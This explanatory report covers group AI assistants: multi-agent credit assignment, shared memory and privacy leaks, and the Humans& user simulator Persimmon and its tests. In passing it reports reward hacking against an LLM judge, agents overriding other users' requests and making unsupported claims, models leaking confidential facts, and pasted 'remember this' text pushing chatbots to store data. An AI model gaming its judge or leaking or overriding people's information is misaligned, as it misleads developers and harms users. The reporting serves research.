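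Crediting the right actions is harder when people are involved. Zhang shows that a record of what everyone wrote, what the model did and how things ended may not reveal whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose the model recommends a supplier and the deal goes well. The buyer may have rescued a bad recommendation in a phone call that the model had no access to. To measure the model's effect, a researcher would have to return to the same situation and try a different recommendation, which is possible in a simulation but not with real employees.

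In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulated user produces thoughts and reactions as well as replies, and the researchers turn these into coaching notes on each of the assistant's messages. The assistant sees the notes only during training, so it has to learn to do without them. For a long conversation, the notes provide some guidance at every turn in addition to the final score, but this guidance is only as good as the simulated reactions.

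### Who gets the credit

When a model works in a group, the developer has to divide credit among participants as well as over time. The simplest scheme gives every participant the same credit, based on the team's result. If the team picks a good supplier, an assistant that sent 40 pointless reminders still gets full credit and learns to send more.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead subtract the result the team would have had without the participant:

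credit = team result with the participant − team result without it

If the team's decision is worth 0.8 with the assistant and 0.7 without it, the assistant gets a reward of 0.1. It gets no reward if the team would have reached 0.8 anyway. This suits the Humans& plan because the company trains only its model and has no reason to reward it for the buyer's work.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of models, in which one model reasoned about a maths problem and the other wrote the answer. Compared with a shared reward, it improved accuracy on the main test for all four base models, but only by one to two percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, one model's accuracy rose from 25% to 35%, while another's fell from 57.5% to 45%.

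The subtraction also cannot measure the contribution of the model that writes the answer, because without that model there is no answer to score. It can miss useful work too. If both the buyer and the assistant notice that the minimum order has gone up, removing either one does not change the score, so the assistant gets no credit for noticing.

Researchers can also measure the effect of a single message. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes C3, a method that returns to a point in an exchange between agents, tries other messages and runs each version to the end. Long collaboration needs something close to this, since one remark in the first week may matter more than the next 50. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation required rises with the length of the exchange and the number of messages.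 The kind of project Humans& had in mind would therefore require the most computation.

### Habits that suit only the training partners

Real colleagues adapt to an assistant, and start to ignore one that nags them. A frozen simulator always reacts in the same way. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several participants can learn at once, so a model can practise with partners who adapt to its behaviour. It can learn to divide up work, pass on information and leave a job to somebody better placed to do it.

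A model can also learn habits that work only with the partners it trained with. Researchers often study this with Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Two cooks that train together may settle on one always passing to the left, and that cook may then collide with a newcomer who does the opposite. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained with a standard method scored 18.49 with their original partners and 2.99 with new ones. Agents trained with another learning rule, Disco103, scored 2.81 and 9.96. A developer who tested only with the original partners would have chosen the method that did worse with new ones.

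Simulated office colleagues might always write "looks fine" when they approve something. A model trained with them would take the phrase as approval, but a real lawyer might write it after reading only the first page.

A model can also learn to leave the work to its partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-player game. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, but a player who works loses 0.4. A player with a hard-working partner does best by doing nothing and collecting 1, while the partner gets 0.6. If two players who have both learned to do nothing are paired, each gets 0. Similarly, an assistant trained with buyers who always chased late quotes might never learn to chase them, and then nobody would chase them when a buyer expected the assistant to do it.

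Qu and colleagues' remedy is to train each player against an adversary that behaves much like its usual partner but makes damaging changes. They tested this by pairing language models of different sizes, which had not trained together, to debate maths problems. The share of problems that both models got right rose from 71.1% to 84.8% for one pair and by about two to four percentage points for the other five. The method seems to help, but the models were small and each problem had a single correct answer, unlike the choice of a supplier.

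Other researchers vary the training partners or give agents something in common. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains a model with partners that differ in how far they can adapt, so that it learns to test what a new partner can do and steer towards the best approach they can share. Bulling (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourages agents to focus on the same visible objects, which a stranger can also see, so that they rely less on private signals. *ConventionPlay*'s approach seems more useful for an office assistant, which will work with people who differ in how promptly they respond.

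Much of this research uses short games. AIhub's *Scaling up multi-agent systems* (2026), an interview with the researcher Minghong Geng, points out that a popular test based on the video game StarCraft usually lasts fewer than a hundred steps. Geng and colleagues built a longer test to study what happens over hundreds or thousands of steps.

Language models have had trouble with much simpler collaborations. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online fantasy game, where they had different roles and played at least 50 rounds. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks. Agents stopped communicating properly, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. The test did not include the largest models, such as GPT 5.5, which might do better. But the same failures would ruin a three-week project, and they occurred even though every participant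 was software and answered promptly.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models in four simulated settings, including a group food order and a shared computing budget. In all four, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The users were simulated, but the result favours the Humans& idea of one assistant for the whole group. Some of the problems had simple remedies that needed no further training. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped the agents that shared a budget, and making agents read their messages before ordering fixed some of the failed food orders.

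## How an assistant remembers people and learns from past conversations

An assistant that serves a group has to keep track of what several people said, sometimes weeks apart. A language model works only from its context window and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a remark from week one to affect a reply in week three, a developer has to get it into the window or the weights.

### Ways to carry a conversation forward

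The simplest method is to leave the whole transcript in the window. Developers measure windows in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose ten people each write 50 messages a day, with 30 tokens in each message:

10 × 50 × 30 = 15,000 tokens a day

1,000,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 67 days

They would fill a one-million-token window, the size Google gives for Gemini 3, in about 67 days. At the same rate, the six people choosing a packaging supplier would write 135,000 tokens in 15 working days, so their messages would fit. Documents need far more room. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's window "by orders of magnitude".

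A full transcript loses nothing, but using it takes a lot of computation. On day 60, a one-line question would come with 900,000 tokens of history. The model may also mishandle facts that are already in its context window, as Laban and colleagues found when they repeated a user's earlier messages at every turn.

If a model summarizes each day's 15,000 tokens in 300, a million-token window can hold about nine years of summaries. But the model has to guess which details will matter later. In week one, it might reduce the warehouse manager's remarks to "approves the supplier" and leave out the condition that deliveries be small and frequent. When the minimum order goes up in week three, the summary won't show that this condition may no longer be met. Many products keep a similar document about each user, usually called a profile.

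Retrieval keeps the original messages outside the window and brings back a few when they seem relevant. A separate model turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to a new question, q, and compares it with each passage, p, often with this formula:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for how large the numbers are. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for deliveries and one for print quality. A question about deliveries, (1, 0), would score 0.99 against a remark at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.11 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the software would add the remark about deliveries to the window. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a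 clear meaning.

A search for similar passages can miss useful ones. An email announcing a minimum order of 5,000 boxes might not mention deliveries, so a search based on it could miss the warehouse manager's condition.

The remaining method is to train the model further on the conversations, which changes its weights and takes up no space in the context window. This is hard to do while people are using the model. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an internet forum, the usual result is either catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model could do before, or very small updates, because a day's use yields so little data. Weights would also be a poor place to keep an office's records, because a fact stored there has no date or owner attached and nobody can reliably remove it.

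### Facts and experience

Suppose the supplier search goes badly because nobody asked about minimum orders until week three. An assistant with a good memory could tell the team a year later what went wrong, but one that had learned from it would ask about minimum orders in the first week of the next search, even if the team was now buying pallets and nobody had mentioned the earlier failure.

Researchers call this continual learning, but they disagree about what counts. An article in Lawfare uses the term only for a model that updates the information encoded in it after its initial training, based on what it encounters in use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also counts stored memories and an agent's changes to its own instructions, if they have a lasting effect on how the system behaves. Humans& promised software that would learn from experience,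 which fits either definition.

By the narrower definition, the main chatbots do not learn from their users during conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude's memory is a separate database, which the model consults much as it would an attached file, while its weights stay frozen. In February, S&P Global (2026) made the same point about most deployed systems. Developers collect feedback and train new versions on it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that they keep this training separate from use so that they can test a fixed model before releasing it.

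That slower process is real learning, but it improves the product for everyone rather than for a particular team. Business customers contribute little to it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on content from business workspaces.

An assistant can learn some things by keeping written notes. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto memory" that records users' preferences and feedback. A note that reads "ask about minimum orders before requesting quotes" would change what an agent does next time without any training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes and a large context window can replace changes to a model's weights for most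 practical purposes. This is convincing for rules that somebody can write down, but less so for the judgement Humans& wanted to build, such as deciding whether to interrupt a managing director now or wait until Thursday, which probably takes many examples to learn.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

All three chatbots could remember individual users when Humans& announced its plan. ChatGPT had two kinds of memory, which OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes as separate settings. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, were short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to remember something. Since April 2025, ChatGPT had also drawn on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming.

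OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, acknowledges that saved memories became outdated. Someone who had asked where to eat dinner in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. The new system rewrites its notes as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read a summary of the notes and correct it. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts on OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. About a quarter of answers that depended on the passage of time were still wrong.

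Claude's memory reached individual subscribers before January, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Claude summarized the user's chats and rewrote the summary every 24 hours, with a separate summary for each project. Free users got memory in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a newer design in which Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, so a deadline changed in one conversation is available in the next. Claude also shares this memory with Cowork when Cowork runs in the cloud, which it could not do in January. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

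Google launched Personal Intelligence in the United States on 14 January, six days before Humans& announced its plan. This test feature lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches*, 2026). When a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, Gemini can look up the booking, the flight and earlier restaurant reservations, then condense what it finds to fit its context window, a step Google calls context packing. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested Gemini in June and July and found that it also kept facts from ordinary conversations but showed users no list of them.

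Remembering individual users therefore did little to set the Humans& plan apart. When He told TechCrunch that a model with better memory understands its user better, three much larger companies were already selling products based on that idea. Memory of a group was rarer. OpenAI had kept personal memory out of group chats, and its shared projects had a common memory but no way to start a conversation about what was in it. Humans& would have something its rivals lacked if it could build an assistant that remembered what each group member had said and used it at the right moment.

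### How well memory works

Many tests of long-term memory involve a single user. LongMemEval, which researchers often use, has 500 questions about chat histories that span about 33 months, according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026). Some of the questions are about facts that changed during the chats, and the system should give the latest value.

Newer tests focus on such changes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test that covers periods from a week to three months and deducts marks for answers that rely on outdated memories. The four language models in the study often reused outdated information, and the six memory systems did only slightly better. *MemOps* (2026) scores remembering, updating and forgetting separately, so a developer can see whether a wrong answer happened because the system never saved the fact or because it failed to replace it.

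*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for group conversations. GPT-5 wrote the conversations, which are workplace discussions in finance, technology, healthcare and manufacturing. In them, people argue, make mistakes and sometimes reverse decisions. According to *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026), each of the four sets has 30,000 messages, and the benchmark has 745 questions in all. Every question comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who is asking.

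The best system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%. On questions about changed decisions, no system scored above 27.1%, and Mem0 scored 4.7% because it stored new statements beside obsolete ones. Systems also struggled with differences in vocabulary, such as when an engineer writes "PPO", the name of a training method, where a manager writes "alignment". The best score on these questions was 37.7%. Systems did much better when the right response was to say that the conversation did not contain the answer.

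BM25, an old method of keyword search, averaged 43.2% and beat four of the five dedicated memory systems. It cost almost nothing to set up, while the alternatives cost up to $51 for each set of conversations. Yang and colleagues conclude that condensing a discussion destroys information about who was replying to whom and in what words. They are probably right, but their test put the memory systems at a disadvantage by having them write their notes with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The researchers also kept only questions that a search-based assistant had failed to answer, so scores in everyday use should be higher.

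In the error analysis, the system failed on 41% to 79% of questions because it did not find the right message, and on only 7% to 24% after finding it. A group assistant would therefore benefit more from a better way of finding messages than from a more intelligent model.

Groups also produce contradictions that software should not resolve. If the head of finance says one delivery a week is enough and the warehouse manager later says two, the second statement does not replace the first, because the two people disagree. A new figure does replace an old one when the fact itself has changed, such as when a supplier raises its minimum order from 500 boxes to 2,000. Memory systems designed for one user tend to overwrite the older entry in both cases. For a group, each note needs at least an author and a date, and the old minimum order is worth keeping in case somebody asks why the plan changed.

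### What Ana told the assistant

Suppose Ana tells a team's assistant in a private chat that she is leaving in March. A week later, Ben asks it whether the team has enough people for the spring. Ana's message is the most relevant item in its memory, so a good retrieval system will find it. How much of that message, if any, may the assistant use in its answer to Ben?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, offers a way to answer. It holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that this depends on people's roles, the purpose and the accepted norms, rather than simply on whether the information is public or private. Ana may already have told the personnel department, which needs the date to arrange her final pay, but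 it would be inappropriate for the assistant to tell Ben before she does.

The assistant can use whatever Ben is entitled to see, such as the staff list, planned leave and the project schedule. It should not mention Ana's departure or assure him that staffing is secure. Advising him to find cover for Ana's work in March would also reveal the secret, as would refusing to discuss Ana if the assistant discusses everyone else freely. The safest reply is one it would have given if Ana had said nothing. It can list the people currently assigned and add that they may know of changes the schedule doesn't show. It could also ask Ana privately whether she wants Ben to know.

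As a result, Ben may waste a few weeks on a plan that won't work. The same could happen if a human colleague kept Ana's confidence, and most people would think that colleague had behaved properly.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make such distinctions. The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and asked models to write messages on their behalf to recipients such as doctors, landlords and employers. A person's high blood pressure, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. GPT-5 labelled which facts suited which message while playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and the researchers scored only the cases where all three agreed.

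A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in any unsuitable message across five attempts. GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts and included 56.6% of those it should have shared. GPT-4o leaked fewer facts (14.8%) but also included fewer of the necessary ones (44.0%). Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4%, and Qwen-3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaked 69.1%. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

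Small risks add up in this kind of test. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n replies is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one leak is 23% after five replies and 87% after 40. GPT-5's measured leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, before the researchers repeated the prompts. An assistant that answers a team every day for a year has far more chances to reveal Ana's secret.

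These are 2025 models, and training can improve the result. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's leaks below 5% over 48 tasks, down from about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be helpful may lead it to volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Humans& wanted to train for helpfulness over long periods, so it would need to test for such leaks.

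Office work seems especially difficult. In *CI-Work*, which simulates agents handling company information, leading models broke the rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and those that did the work better often leaked more. *GateMem* (2026) comes closest to Ana's situation, because many people write to one shared memory and then ask it questions. The system receives the access rules and the identity of the person asking. Some questions test whether it recovers information that somebody has asked it to forget. The results below are percentages for the office part of the test.

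| Model and type of memory | Correct answers to people entitled to them | Failures to protect restricted information | Failures to forget | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4, search with access rules | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole transcript | 90.3 | 19.3 | 6.8 | 67.9 |

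The overall score multiplies the share of correct answers by the shares of restricted and deleted information that the system handled properly, so an assistant that answers well but leaks information scores low. Lack of space did not cause the failures, since an average office conversation in the test has only about 7,000 tokens. Many of the questions were deliberately tricky, and some asked for a yes or no about a deleted fact. An innocent question like Ben's would probably cause fewer failures.

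A developer could remove Ana's private messages from the context window whenever Ben asks something, instead of relying on the model to keep them secret. Ben would then get the same answer whether or not Ana had written, so the model could not reveal what she said. But the assistant could no longer use private remarks to help the group. If the warehouse manager privately objected to a supplier, the assistant would not see the objection and could not respond by steering the discussion towards delivery times. Humans& had promised help of this kind, which requires a model that can use private information without revealing it.

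### Consent, deletion and old mistakes

Ana chose to give the assistant the information, but she may not have expected the assistant to keep it. Jarin and colleagues gave five chatbots the details of two invented people in ordinary requests, without asking them to remember anything. ChatGPT stored 81% of the 83 kinds of personal information and Claude 31%, although Claude kept all the financial details. On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the products' memory pages showed, and users can't sensibly agree to the storage of facts they can't see.

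The problem got worse when the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", with Microsoft Copilot's share rising from 40% to 65%. Someone in an office could trigger this by forwarding an email and asking for a summary.

Consent is harder still when people talk about one another. Claude's memory can include details about people in a user's work and life, so Ben's account might hold a note about Ana that she cannot read or delete. Anthropic's business plans also give employers some access. Owners cannot view a member's individual memories, but exports of the organisation's data include memory entries and even "incognito" chats, which Ana might reasonably assume were hidden from her employer.

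Assistants often keep information from a chat after the user deletes it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source, such as a file. Its "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Anthropic keeps memory entries when a user deletes the conversation they came from, although the user can delete them separately. If an organisation turns Claude's memory off, the entries stay in storage, and members cannot view or delete them until the organisation turns memory on again.

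Jarin and colleagues then deleted everything they could. When asked directly, ChatGPT still revealed information at a rate of 26.7%, and Copilot at 23.8%. Claude's rate was 0.6% and Gemini's was zero, though both leaked a little in other tests. These figures are rough because the study used only two invented people. OpenAI also says deletions can take time to take effect. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that some companies delete more thoroughly than others. A group assistant has more to clean up, because it may already have used Ana's message in a summary, a staffing plan and a reply to somebody else.

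Mistakes persist in the same way. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may treat concert tickets bought for a brother as evidence of the user's own taste, suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Unlike a wrong reply, a wrong note can affect every later conversation, and the user may never see it. In the supplier search, the assistant might record the designer's silence during leave as approval of the print samples. A weekly summary could repeat the error, and by week three the assistant would have two documents that seemed to confirm each other. If each note linked to the message it was based on, the buyer could check and find that the designer had never replied.

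## Persimmon, the model that simulates people (September to November 2026)

Humans& released its first model, Persimmon, on 10 September 2026. It is a user simulator that writes what people might say in a group chat, including vague or unhelpful messages. Its purpose is to help train the assistant the company had promised in January. An assistant that learns from the outcome of long projects needs many projects to practise on, and Humans& could not get enough of them from real teams.

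### Why the people came first

Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant on 1,000 versions of the supplier search, with eight attempts at each so that the training process can compare them. At three weeks per project, one team of six would need about 460 years to complete all 8,000. Simulating the colleagues avoids delays such as waiting for the designer to come back from leave.

The company described its training in these terms shortly before the release. In a press release of 1 September, reprinted in *humans&*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, Humans& says that its reinforcement learning "simulates long-horizon human and AI interaction" to capture the long-term consequences of what each side does.

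An ordinary chatbot would play the colleagues badly. As the lawyer in the supplier search, for example, it might list every objection at once, while the real lawyer sends two on Tuesday and remembers the third after the managing director has signed. Training against it would make the problem worse. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* explains that reinforcement learning exploits the unrealistic features of a simulator. If some odd wording makes the simulated user cooperate, a large enough training run will find it, whether or not a person would react the same way.

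The press release of 1 September also announced a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips in Oregon, supplied by the cloud company DeepInfra. Georges Harik, a co-founder of Humans&, had been a lead investor in DeepInfra. On 2 November the newsletter AlphaSignal described software that Humans& had released to address a bottleneck in such clusters. Some machines, called samplers, run the current model to produce practice conversations. Others, called trainers, use the results to adjust the model's weights. The samplers need the new weights often, or they will keep producing conversations with an outdated model, but the full set can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

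The software, Weight Teleportation, sends only the changes. It compares the old and new weights bit by bit and writes a 0 where they match and a 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 1001 give 0010. Most of the result is zeros, which compress well. In the company's benchmark, an update to a 445-gigabyte model shrank to 2.65 gigabytes, and the samplers paused for 0.22 seconds, compared with about six seconds for another method. The benchmark assumed that each training step changed 0.085% of the model, and the savings would be smaller if more of it changed. The result is evidence that the company is seriously preparing for large-scale practice, but it doesn't measure the quality of the simulated people.

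### What a group simulator has to decide

Few details are available about how Humans& trained Persimmon. According to a 16 September post from the newsletter Model Context Experience, also reprinted by Simplify, the company trained the model to behave like a person instead of a helpful assistant. It reportedly found group conversations useful for this because there are many of them, in Slack for example, and the people in them give less help and context than chatbots do. The post does not identify whose conversations Humans& used.

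The company's two tests give a better idea of Persimmon's inputs. One starts with a scenario in which three university students have a presentation due in four days. Two have drafted their sections, while the third has missed a planning call and uploaded only an outline. Part of their shared grade depends on how they rate one another's contributions, and they meet in a chat to decide how to finish. The other test gives the model facts that a particular person knew. A simulator therefore needs at least a situation, some private knowledge and the conversation so far.

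Microsoft's earlier simulator, UserLM-8b, had an easier task. It simulates only one user, who takes turns with an assistant, so it never has to decide who speaks. Featherless' *UserLM-8b* describes a model that receives a "task intent" (what the user wants) and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message and predicts when the user would end the conversation.

In a group chat, somebody or something has to decide that every time. One way to set out the problem is to split the probability of the next event into parts:

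P(next event) = P(who writes) × P(how long they wait) × P(what they write)

Each part depends on the conversation so far and on the parts before it. In the students' chat, the most realistic next event may be that the third student writes nothing while the other two gradually become less polite. A chatbot playing all three would probably have the third apologise, explain the missed call and offer a timetable. The chat would then be unrealistic even if each message were well written.

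Developers disagree about how to train for this. The simplest method is to imitate the words people wrote. *HumanLM* (2026) instead trains a simulator to match a user's underlying state. The simulator generates several descriptions of that state, a language model compares them and scores how well each matches the real user, and GRPO, the method described earlier, makes the better ones more likely. This seems well suited to office chat, where "fine" can mean approval or exhaustion, but it depends on the scoring model to recognise which is meant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who built an open simulator called OSim, found that training against a language-model judge led to reward hacking, in which a model learns tricks that raise its score without doing the job better. They wrote detectors that reduced the problem.

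A cheaper approach is to change the model's instructions rather than the model itself. PulseAugur, a site that tracks AI research, lists *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a paper about users who are unclear, impatient or reluctant to share information. Its method adds a short set of directions to the simulator's prompt, covering traits such as tone, pace and how much to disclose, while keeping the task the same. A developer can then test one agent against many personalities. However, a personality that a researcher makes up may be more consistently impatient than any real office worker.

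### The Multi-User Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine be judged by whether a questioner could tell it from a person. Humans& adapted the idea to groups in its Multi-User Turing Test, in which the model takes part in a group scenario like the students' chat. After eight turns, an automated judge tries to tell the model's writing from people's. A score of 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

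Persimmon scored 18%, and Persimmon Ultra, a later version, scored 48%, a large improvement in a couple of months. If the score is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistakes the model for the people, the judge correctly identified Persimmon about four times in five and Ultra about half the time. Half is what guessing would produce, so Ultra has almost no room left to improve on this test.

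The score depends on the judge, though. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part in the conversations. These readers judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual people. A judge that only reads a transcript cannot ask probing questions, and it may be wrong about how people write. Those models are old, and the judge Humans& used was good enough to catch the first Persimmon. But a result of 48% could mean that Ultra writes like a group of people, or that it no longer shows the signs this judge looks for.

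The second possibility is more likely if Humans& used the judge in training. Model Context Experience wrote that the company set up its tests "to train the model", though this may be loose wording. If it is literal, the test should be repeated with a judge that was not used to train Ultra. One suitable kind of judge is the discriminator in Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a project on simulated shoppers. This is a separate program trained on real and synthetic conversations until it can detect small differences in style. A developer could train a new one for each version of a simulator.

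The Collective Turing Test, published in 2025, had already tested whether people could tell simulated group conversations from real ones. Researchers collected discussions from Reddit, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write discussions on the same topics, and showed readers the real and artificial versions side by side. Readers mistook the artificial ones for human 39% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the first Persimmon's 18%, because the Reddit study used human readers and conversations between strangers, who have no shared project and no reason to remember what anyone said last week. The study does show that even models from 2024 could write a passable group conversation when the stakes were low.

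A higher score is not always better, either. In a study published in PNAS in May 2026, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time. Although 73% is an excellent result in a contest of deception, it is an error in a simulator, because a model that really behaved like people would be chosen half the time. GPT-4.5 behaved as the judges expected a person to behave, which real colleagues often don't do.

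### The Trickle Test

Chatbots tend to put everything they have into the first reply. People mention one thing, get distracted and come back with another. The Trickle Test measures this difference, and Model Context Experience explains how it works:

1. Humans& takes a real conversation and identifies facts that one participant knew.
2. It gives the model those facts.
3. The model plays that participant as the conversation is replayed turn by turn.
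4. At each turn, the test compares what the model has revealed with what the person had revealed by then.

In this invented example, the warehouse manager knew five things about deliveries when the supplier search began. The table shows how many the manager had shared after each of their first five messages.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
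| Real manager | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Typical chatbot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Good simulator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Model that reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The average gap is a simple score, and Humans& may use a different one. The chatbot scores badly because it reveals everything, including a fifth fact that the manager never mentioned. The model that reveals nothing scores almost as badly. A good version of the test would also check which facts came out and in what order, since a manager who complains about parking before mentioning the delivery limit differs from one who mentions the limit first.

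This is probably the more useful of the two tests for training an assistant. An assistant can't learn to ask good questions from colleagues who tell it everything in their first message. If the simulated manager doesn't mention the delivery limit until someone asks about smaller orders, the assistant has to learn that it should ask about them.

The test measures pace in turns rather than elapsed time, so a lawyer who replies after two minutes and one who replies after two days would get the same score if they revealed the same facts in the same order. In a three-week project, the two-day delay may matter most, because the assistant has to decide whether to wait, send a reminder or ask someone else. The test also replays a conversation that has already happened. If the other participants' messages stay as they were, it cannot show how the simulated manager would respond to a question that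 nobody asked the real one.

### Keeping it up for 80 turns

Persimmon did much worse on a longer test. It scored 60.7% for coherence over 80 turns, against 98.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Simplify lists both figures among its criticisms of the company but doesn't explain how coherence was measured. Coherence normally means that a conversation continues to make sense and that the people in it don't contradict themselves without reason.

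An eight-turn test could easily miss this weakness. Suppose the figure is the share of conversations that are still coherent at the end, and that the risk of going wrong is the same at every turn. The risk per turn, r, is then given by:

(1 − r)⁸⁰ = 0.607, so r ≈ 0.6%

At that rate, about 95% of conversations would still be coherent after eight turns, but only about 15% after 300. GPT-6 Astra's risk per turn would be 0.02%, about 30 times lower. Real conversations probably don't fail at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why a simulator can look convincing in a short test and be unreliable for the long projects it was built for.

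A simulated colleague who forgets what they said earlier would also harm the assistant's training. If the warehouse manager insists on two deliveries at turn 10 but accepts one at turn 60 for no reason, the assistant gains nothing by remembering the condition. Over enough training runs, it could learn that early objections don't matter.

The target should be below 100%, because people forget what they agreed to, misread messages and change their minds without saying so. A fair test would score real 80-turn chats the same way and use the result as the target. GPT-6 Astra might score above that target. Even so, most of Persimmon's failures are probably unlike human ones, and realistic forgetfulness is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 38 points.

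The two models' strengths suggest a trade-off. General assistants are very good at keeping long conversations coherent but tend to make every participant too helpful, and training a model to be less helpful may reduce that coherence. A developer could use a general assistant to track what each participant knows and wants, and a simulator to write the messages.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

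A simulator can pass for human and still mislead a developer. Suppose 30% of real lawyers would object to a clause in the supplier's contract, but the simulated lawyer always approves it, in natural language. A judge reading one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong, since most real lawyers would approve it too. An assistant trained with the simulator would never encounter the objection.

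Simulated people often seem to vary less than real ones. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared AI-generated survey answers with those of 604 people. Both sets of answers led to the same conclusion, but the AI-generated set contained far fewer distinct answers. That may be good enough for a company choosing between two designs, but it is worse for training an assistant, which can learn to handle unusual colleagues only if its training includes them.

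The User-Sim Index is an attempt to measure such differences. It scores how closely a simulator resembles real users in how they behave during a conversation and how they rate it afterwards. Its human data comes from running all 165 tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses simulated customers, with 451 real people. The index compares 31 simulators with those people.

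The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they seldom showed frustration or left things ambiguous. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones, an effect the researchers call "easy mode". Simulated customers also gave more positive ratings, whereas people's judgements varied across eight aspects of quality. More capable models were not necessarily better at simulating users, which supports the decision by Humans& to train a model specifically for that task.

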